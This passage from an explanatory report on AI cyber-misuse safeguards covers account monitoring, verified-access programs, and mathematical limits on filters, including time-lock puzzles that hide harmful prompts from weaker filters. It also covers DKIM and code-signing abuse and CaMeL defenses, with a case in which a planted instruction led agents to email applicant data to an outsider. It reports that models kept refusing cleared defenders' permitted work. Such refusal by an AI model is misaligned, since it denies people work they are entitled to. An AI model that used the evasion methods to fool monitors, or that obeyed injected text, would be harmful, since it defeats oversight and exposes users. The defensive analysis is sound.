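Requests that look legitimate individually may look suspicious together. For example, a user may claim to be testing one company but scan thirty, and no single scan would reveal the contradiction. This is why AI companies also monitor activity across an account.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behavior to MITRE's catalog of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

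The group behind the November 2025 campaign had a risk score of 100, but counting techniques would not have singled it out. It used Claude for 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it had Claude link the techniques into a continuous operation and choose many of the next steps itself. A monitor therefore has to follow how requests connect, which is harder than counting suspicious ones.

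The clearest single marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement, using one compromised computer to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But authorized testers also practice lateral movement, because their clients want to know how far an intruder could get. The study included only banned accounts, so it does not show how many honest testers the same signals would flag.

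Monitoring also takes time. The espionage group had already broken into some of its targets by the time its activity triggered detection. Attackers can spread their work across several accounts so that each has a shorter record, or use stolen access keys to hide in an honest customer's activity. For its most capable models, Anthropic has added safeguards that immediately block some activities, such as developing ransomware, no matter who is asking. It now sends riskier work that defenders also need to do through a program for verified users.

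### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its program first, announcing it in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic was much more restrictive at the time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had access to Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview.

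The same request can get a different answer depending on the account it comes from. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the standard version of GPT-5.5 declined by default to write an attack on a published flaw, but wrote it for a verified user. It declined to try the attack on a live system, even for the verified user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, tried it. Nothing in the request showed that the user had permission to attack that system, so the decision depended on what OpenAI knew about the account.

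OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red adds specialized models for authorized attacks and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. It also monitors use, and since September it has required individual members to log in with hardware security keys.

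The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
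| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, but they are mostly the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the test does not show how much Blue helps with ordinary defense. Blue's value also depends on the model. With OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red reduces refusals.

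### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic made its program much more widely available in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, even the lowest tier now includes the latest Mythos models, and individuals on paid plans can apply for that tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, confirming that a flaw is real |
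| Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. An established testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

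No tier allows extortion, attacks that knock a service offline or the mass destruction of data. Verification supplements account monitoring, because Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

### Honest testers who are shut out

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their safeguards block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them even after they had been cleared to use it, and Anthropic warns its members that permitted work may still be blocked.

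The rules most disadvantage people without an institution behind them. Neither company lets independent researchers apply for the tier that covers exploit development, however good their record. A new testing firm may have to wait a year. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is delaying reviews. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons unrelated to honesty for turning down organizations, such as being subject to a government that could force them to hand over access, or serving mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

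The two companies describe their programs without saying how many applicants they reject or how many of those are legitimate, so the real number corresponding to the 190 people turned away in the example is unknown.

### What a verified identity leaves open

Verified access has become a target for attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes groups that try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. The cyberattacks it describes involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found none that used Fable or Mythos. This finding is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects and Mythos had few users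 for much of that period.

The reporting period also ended before Anthropic opened Mythos to individuals, so the report cannot show how well the larger program resists abuse. A larger program helps more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to get approved.

Even when identity checks establish that someone is a real security professional, they don't show that the person is authorized to test a particular system. That authorization can end when a contract does, and a qualified tester can attack a company that never hired them. In one case in the same report, an attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

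## What can be proved about detectors that judge by appearance

A security tester and a criminal can send a model the same request, and no detector that reads only the request can tell them apart. Most attacks resemble harmless content less closely. Statisticians can measure how similar two kinds of input are, and that similarity limits how well any possible detector can separate them.

### A ceiling for every detector

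Suppose a mail filter checks only whether a message links to a new website and whether it asks for payment. The percentages here are invented.

| What the filter sees | Share of harmless messages | Share of harmful messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Payment request only | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Link only | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Both | 5% | 20% | +15 |

The filter cannot distinguish between messages in the same row. Flagging a row adds its harmful share to the detection rate and its harmless share to the false positive rate, so the gap between the two rates changes by the number in the last column. The gap is largest when the filter flags only the last two rows. It then detects 50% of harmful messages and flags 20% of harmless ones, a gap of 30 percentage points.

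This largest possible gap is called the total variation distance. It is 0 when harmful and harmless inputs look identical to the detector, 1 when they never look the same, and 0.3 in this example. If $P(x)$ is the share of harmless inputs with features $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the share of harmful ones, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|Q(x) - P(x)\right|$$

The sum counts both the positive and the negative differences, which are equal in total, so the formula halves it. Every detector that sees only these features obeys

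$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Flagging at random doesn't help, since a detector that flags half the messages in a row gets only half of that row's difference.

At a distance of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can therefore catch at most 31% of harmful inputs. The filter in the table would catch 4%, because it could flag only a fifth of the messages in the last row without exceeding that false positive rate. A detector can get close to 31% only if many harmful inputs have features that harmless ones almost never have.

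In 1998, Christian Cachin used a related limit in a theory of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one. He measured the difference between ordinary messages and those with hidden content by their relative entropy, in bits. If the difference is $\varepsilon$ bits, a detector that never raises a false alarm misses a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. At half a bit, it misses at least 70.7% of hidden messages, and at zero bits no detector can do better than guessing.

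### What the payload gives away

An attacker who could copy every feature of harmless content would reduce the distance to zero. The main obstacle is that the payload still has to work. A setup script that steals a private file has to read the file and send it somewhere, which most setup scripts don't need to do. Wagner and Soto's condition for evasion, that some working attack must also look normal, is the same constraint stated without probabilities.

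A working payload may still not affect the features that a particular detector reads. For example, a malicious project's README can match an honest project's, so the distance is zero for a detector that reads only the README, but it may be large for one that records network connections. The bound therefore applies only to the chosen features, not to all the evidence.

An extra feature can increase the distance but never reduce it, because a detector can ignore the feature. In the earlier example of the security testers, 80% of honest testers and 2% of attackers passed an identity check. Their requests were identical, so the distance is 0 for the text of the requests, but it is 0.78 for the result of the check.

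Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, tested how detection depends on the content a detector is given. They studied attacks divided among several cooperating AI agents, where the harmful program appears only after the last agent puts the pieces together. As with Fomin's scores, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A published prompt-injection detector scored between 0.82 and 0.84 when the attack was only split up, and about 0.50 when each piece also resembled normal tool output.

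A check for whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object separated attacks from harmless text perfectly, while giving the detector all the pieces as one long text did not help. In full runs on four models, the attack succeeded 58% to 100% of the time when monitors looked at one piece at a time. It never succeeded in 50 attempts per model when a monitor decoded the assembled pieces first. That monitor knew in advance which family of encodings the attacker used, so Hu and Wang treat it as a measure of what is possible, not as a practical defense.

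Measuring the distance on old attacks can be misleading. On one standard test, a classifier that saw only the lengths of the texts scored 0.940, nearly as well as one that read them. When Hu and Wang gave the attacks the same lengths as the harmless examples, the length-only classifier fell to chance. An attacker can easily make the same change. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that people who try to detect AI-written essays can query AI systems to learn how those systems write. A security team is in a worse position because it can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

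### Judging many messages together

The total variation bound was central to a 2023 debate about recognizing AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied a version of it to the same score that Hu and Wang used. At a total variation distance of 0.3, the best possible score is 0.755. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, the distance shrinks and the best score any detector can get falls.

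*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) offered a more hopeful result for detectors that see many texts from the same source. If the distance for one text is $\delta$, the distance for $n$ independent texts is at least

$$1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

For $\delta = 0.3$, 82 texts are enough to raise the distance to 0.95. For $\delta = 0.05$, it takes about 2,950.

The same calculation helps explain why AI companies monitor whole accounts. But the formula assumes that all of an attacker's requests are drawn independently from the harmful kind. An attacker can reduce $\delta$ by mixing in ordinary work and reduce $n$ by using several accounts. Real requests are often connected, though, and the connection can also be evidence.

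### When almost every request is harmless

A detector can have a high detection rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. In a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

| | Requests | Flagged |
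|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only ten correct alarms, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms, and nearly half of those remaining would be real.

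Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a detector far more than missed attacks do.

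He also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

The total variation bound is much more restrictive when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the total variation distance is 0.3, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a company wants at least half of its alarms to be real. The false positive rate can then be at most about 0.003%, so the detector can catch at most about 30% of the attacks, however well it is trained.

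A false alarm matters less if it only triggers another check, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Of the million requests, the detector sends 10,089 to the second check, and about 90 of those are harmful. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it flags 81 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones. But detectors that rely on the same features tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check helps most when it uses different evidence.

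### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

The total variation bound holds even for a detector with unlimited computing power. A real filter may also run out of time before it finds evidence that is present. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen to a filter that screens prompts for a language model.

In this setup, the filter stands between users and a powerful model that its operators do not trust. The operators can train the filter by sending test prompts to the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter runs much faster than the model and must let nearly all harmless prompts through.

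The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number $n$, and repeats this $t$ times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so using many computers in parallel doesn't avoid the delay. The maker builds $n$ by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut.

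As a toy example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so $n$ is 77, and the puzzle requires ten squarings starting from 2. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker instead calculates $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and divides it by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is $2^4 = 16$. In a real puzzle, the primes are far too large for anyone to find by factoring $n$, and the solver may need billions of steps.

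Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. To anyone who has not solved the puzzle, the result looks like random numbers. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker can have a model use these numbers instead to write a prompt that reads like any other innocent prompt. The target model is specially built to recover the numbers from the prompt, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request.

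The theorem covers any original model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such pair, there is an altered model and a way of writing disguised prompts with these properties:

- The altered model answers a hidden request almost exactly as the original would answer it openly.
- It behaves normally on nearly all innocent prompts.
- No filter that is much faster than the model can distinguish disguised prompts from innocent ones more than slightly better than by guessing.

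The theorem depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that nobody can solve such puzzles much faster.

The total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt is close to 1, so a detector with enough time could separate them almost perfectly, as the altered model does. The difference is in the text, but the filter can't compute it. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn built a theory of steganography on similar computational limits. They proved that people can hide messages from any detector with realistic computing power, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

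### Answers whose harm is hard to recognize

A filter that reads the model's answer has more information, and it can catch a harmful answer even when the prompt looked innocent. But the final version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), proves that such filters can fail too, even if they run for longer than the model.

The proof again uses an altered model, which this time hides a puzzle in its answers. The puzzle is quick to create but takes far longer to solve than either the model or the filter can run. The proof also defines its own measure of harm, which solves the puzzle and counts the answer as harmful because of the solution. This measure represents the answer's eventual effect in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

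Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that reduces costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. The harm might become clear only after the company had followed the plan. They also point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt classifiers that check answers for a known danger, such as a working method for making a poison. If someone hides the method in a form that takes a long time to decode, the reader has to spend that time too.

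Glukhov and colleagues had earlier shown that a model could encrypt a harmful answer so that a censor could not read it, but one of their attacks required the model and the user to share a secret. The time-lock version needs no shared secret, because anyone who does the computation can open the puzzle.

### How far the theorems reach

According to *Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, the theorem shows that for every honest model, someone could build a malicious one that a weaker filter could not protect against. It does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as applying to every system that protects a model with a filter.

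The 2025 paper admits that the altered model "may exhibit contrived behavior". No honest developer would have a reason to build a model that searches ordinary prompts for hidden puzzles. The paper defends the model by noting that flaws that look artificial in theory have sometimes caused real losses. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. That is a reason not to ignore such a flaw, but it isn't evidence that this one will appear in a real model. The final version adds experiments in which existing filters missed many disguised requests. Better training might fix the weaknesses those experiments found in particular filters, but it cannot fix the weakness the theorem describes.

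The theorem matters most to someone who must guarantee the safety of a model they did not build and cannot inspect. A regulator in that position can't rule out the malicious version, so a fast filter around the model is not enough to guarantee safety. The theorem matters less to a company that trained its own model, because the company knows much more about it.

The result on prompts also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model takes $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some unspecified $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the model takes a trillion steps and $\varepsilon$ is one half, for example, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It would not cover a filter that took ten billion steps, a hundredth as many as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing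 resources comparable to the model's own, but unless $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, this theorem supports only a weaker claim.

Variants of the theorem in the 2025 paper remove the speed requirement and cover every filter with realistic computing power. But they assume that the malicious model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.

Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the time-lock theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. They add that such a filter would seem pointless, since its owner could use it in place of the model and would have to make sure it was safe too. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a second model for everything. But judging whether a request is harmful is a narrower job than answering it, and a company might trust a model to judge requests but not to answer them.

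A filter could also rewrite each prompt instead of accepting or rejecting it. Changing the words would normally destroy the hidden numbers, but Ball and colleagues prove that some disguises can survive this too. These disguises use techniques from watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that its source remains detectable after editing, and they survive any kind of edit that the watermark survives. The result does not cover a filter that can rewrite the prompt thoroughly enough to remove the watermark, though such a filter might also lose what the user wanted to ask.

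### Monitors that read the model's internal states

The theorems apply to filters outside the model. In the proof about prompts, the altered model eventually decrypts the harmful request, so the request must appear somewhere in its computation. A monitor that examined the right part of the computation could read the request without solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that safety requires access to a model's internal workings.

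Several groups use probes, which are simple calculations on a model's internal states, to detect harmful requests. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that its probes still detected malicious prompts when the attacker asked the model to encode its answers, although with slightly less confidence. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends monitors of this kind because they are tied to the model's own computation, which can make them harder to evade than filters that read only text. Neither paper tests Ball and colleagues' construction, and a malicious developer might design the model so that its internal states mislead a probe.

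Probes can also learn surface features. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier given only a text's length and its position in the conversation scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard evaluation for such probes. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections.

They then added matched harmless examples to the training data, so that length, position and formatting no longer separated the two groups. Across six models, false alarms on the lookalikes fell to between 3% and 16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for a probe trained without the extra examples. The 95% is for applications seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended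 on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold. The same training data also improved a filter that read only text, so part of the benefit came from better examples rather than access to the model.

### Detectors that can decline to answer

A 2020 theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues gives a more positive guarantee for classifiers that are allowed to abstain from answering. As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, the classifier checks whether any two rules that fit all its training examples disagree about the new input. If so, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that all the fitting rules share, which must be correct if the true rule is among them. An attacker can then make the classifier abstain but cannot make it give a wrong answer, even with an input unlike anything in the training data. The theorem also limits how often the classifier abstains on ordinary inputs.

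The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a known and fairly simple class, and all the training labels to be correct. Nobody has shown that the difference between harmful and harmless requests is that simple, and two people may disagree about how to label the same request. Abstaining also leaves the decision to someone else. If a tester and a criminal sent identical requests, a cautious detector would abstain on both, and whoever decided would need evidence from outside the text.

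## Safeguards that check origin, permission or effect

A safeguard can check where something came from, what it has permission to do, or what would happen if it went ahead, rather than how it looks. Passkeys and verified-access programs, for example, check origin. Attackers have found ways around all three kinds of check, but most of these take more effort than rewording a message.

### Signed email

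Anyone can put any name in the "From" line of an email. DKIM, a widely used standard for signing email, lets the recipient's mail server check which domain vouches for a message:

1. A company publishes a public key in the internet's directory of domain names and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. When the company's server sends a message, it uses the private key to sign a hash of the text and of selected headers, including the "From" line.
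3. The recipient's server looks up the public key and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed the signed parts, the check fails.

A second standard, SPF, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for it. A third, DMARC, accepts a message that passes either check for the domain in the "From" line.

In April 2025, the software developer Nick Johnson received a phishing email that carried a valid Google signature, known as a DKIM signature. Which?, a British consumer organization, describes a "security alert" that appeared to come from a Google no-reply address and told the recipient about a subpoena. The email also got past Google's filters for suspicious email. EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* explains that the attackers got Google to send a real automated alert containing their text, then passed it on with the signature intact. The message passed authentication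 because the signature was valid, although the server that delivered it had no connection to Google, according to Abnormal AI.

The fake page was on Google's website-hosting service, so its address looked right too. Paubox reports that Google said it knew about the campaign and had made fixes.

The signature proved that Google's mail system had signed the text and that nobody had changed it since, but not that Google had chosen the words, addressed the message to Johnson or known of any subpoena. The same problem arises wherever a company's automated emails include text from users, such as a note on an invoice. A mail server could flag messages whose original recipient differs from the actual one, but it would also flag mail from mailing lists and ordinary forwarded mail. A signature also doesn't show that a domain's owner is honest, since criminals can sign mail from domains they register.

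### Signed software

For software signatures, a third party called a certificate authority checks a developer's identity and issues a certificate that links the developer's name to a public key. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the process in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. The developer signs a hash of the program with the private key, and Windows verifies the signature and the certificate when someone installs the program. Certificates expire, but a signature made before the expiry date stays valid if it has a trusted timestamp. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate if they learn that someone has abused it.

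| | Signed email | Signed software |
|---|---|---|
| What a valid signature proves | The domain's mail system signed this text, and nobody has changed the signed parts | Someone with the private key signed this file, and nobody has changed it |
| What the issuer checked | Nothing about the author | Evidence of the developer's identity, at the time of the application |
| What it does not prove | That the domain's owner wrote the text or sent it to this recipient | That the named developer knew about the file, or that the file is harmless |

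Zhao and colleagues examined 1.33 million malware samples that carried some kind of signature. About 82% had signatures that were malformed or did not match the file, often because the attacker had copied them from other software. Windows warns users about these signatures. A copied signature is only a surface feature, and checking the file's hash shows that the signature does not match the file.

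Another 17%, or 228,206 samples, had certificates from recognized authorities. At the time of the study, 91,346 of them still passed Windows' signature check. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates involved.

An attacker can get a valid certificate by stealing a developer's private key, impersonating a real company or inventing one. Zhao and colleagues could determine the method for only 536 of the 11,797 certificates, so their data don't show which method is most common. Revoking a certificate after its key is stolen can disrupt the victim's own customers, because in 78% of such cases the certificate was still used to sign harmless software after the theft.

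### Three-day certificates for sale

Microsoft runs a signing service that issues certificates valid for only 72 hours. Microsoft (2026) describes how a criminal group it calls Fox Tempest abused the service from at least May 2025. Applicants must pass an identity check, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to do so. The group created more than a thousand certificates and sold signing to other criminals, who uploaded malware and got a signed copy back. It charged $5,000 to $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue.

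One customer, a ransomware group, used the service to sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams. The group then bought advertisements that sent people searching for Teams to a fake download page. The installers had the right name and a valid signature, and they gave the attackers lasting access to victims' computers.

The 72-hour limit restricts how long a criminal can sign files with one certificate, but files with timestamped signatures stay valid after the 72 hours, so revocation still matters.

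Microsoft revoked over a thousand certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it also seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. The group responded by trying to move its customers to another signing service. Abuse of Microsoft's service has also continued. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), an analysis by Claude Opus 5.5, describes a program from November named like a phone photo. The program had a three-day Microsoft certificate in the name of an audiovisual company, and Microsoft has since revoked that certificate.

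Zhao and colleagues found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates, but their data ended in 2024. A low rate of abuse may only mean that criminals have not yet learned how to get an issuer's certificates in bulk.

Attackers can also target the certificate issuer. In April 2026, intruders at the certificate authority DigiCert gained access to customers' certificate orders. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it linked to the attackers, and canceled pending orders from uninvolved customers, according to Daily Security Review's *Signed, Sealed, Stolen*.

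### A plan that strangers cannot rewrite

Checking origin is less useful for an agent that reads email, because its user wants it to read messages from strangers too. Another option is to let the agent read anything but prevent what it reads from determining which actions it takes.

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed a design of this kind in 2023. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended it in a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains with an example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

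1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
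4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the notes inherits their tag.
5. Before the document goes out, the interpreter applies a security policy. For example, the policy may allow only recipients the user already trusts and require confirmation for anyone else.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an order to delete the user's files. The order may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything, and the program contains no step for deleting files. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states the guarantee more precisely: because the plan is fixed, untrusted content can affect a run only through the values the plan computes with.

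Those values can still do harm. The attacker could make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob, and Willison's original design would have sent the document there. CaMeL's policy catches this, however genuine the address looks, because the tag shows that it came from the notes. But Bob's real address would have the same tag, so the user may have to confirm it too.

### What CaMeL costs

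*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and banking tasks that Liu used to test detectors. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59. SecureClaw's creators ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so CaMeL might do better if its own developers ran the test.

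The policies may account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Without the policies, an attacker still can't add a step to the plan but may be able to change the address a step uses.

Planning ahead is difficult even without policies, because the privileged model has to write a program that handles information it has never seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this on industrial maintenance tasks with the policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve.

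The design can't handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text. If a user asks a coding agent to install a project by following its README, for example, a planner that never sees the README can't write down the steps. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks consist of tasks that the user's request describes completely, which makes isolation look more practical than it is. In their tests of eight defenses, some of those that control an agent's actions needed up to three times the usual computing resources. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that tracking information flow adds substantial running time.

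### Ways around the separation

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could consult a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider as well.

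Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The text had lost its tag by the time it reached that agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs: one for instructions, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and one for data, which the planning model never sees. They tested it with 949 attacks on each model.

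| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Most of the improvement in security came from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without multi-CaMeL. Strong models may still benefit from the design, because these attacks were fixed, and persistent attackers in the public competition succeeded against all 13 models. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on whether a model has seen a similar attack before.

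Agents that operate a screen have a different weakness. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker cannot add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. For example, an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices may click on an advertisement that imitates one and land on the attacker's website. They tested extra checks, such as asking a second model whether the first had read the screen correctly. These checks are again detectors that judge by appearance, although they guard a much smaller set of actions.

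Tags can also miss information that is revealed when a program skips a step. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so the mark never gets a tag linking it to the balance. A later step could then reveal the mark to a stranger. Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL. An attacker can't directly request such a program, because the planner reads only the user's request, but a plan could have this structure by accident.

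Their alternative, LLMbda, is a programming language for agents whose rules for tracking information have been checked mathematically by computer. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Enforcing such rules therefore doesn't have to halve the number of completed tasks, at least in banking.

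*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks its policies one action at a time, so a plan might run for an hour before the interpreter blocks its last step. *CaMeLoT* translates the plan into a mathematical model and tests it against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can try to repair the plan.

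### Sources and sinks

A safeguard can also check what an action would cause. OpenAI uses a method from software security called source-and-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to an outside party. An attack needs both, so a developer can focus on what the agent can do after it reads a suspicious page instead of blocking the page.

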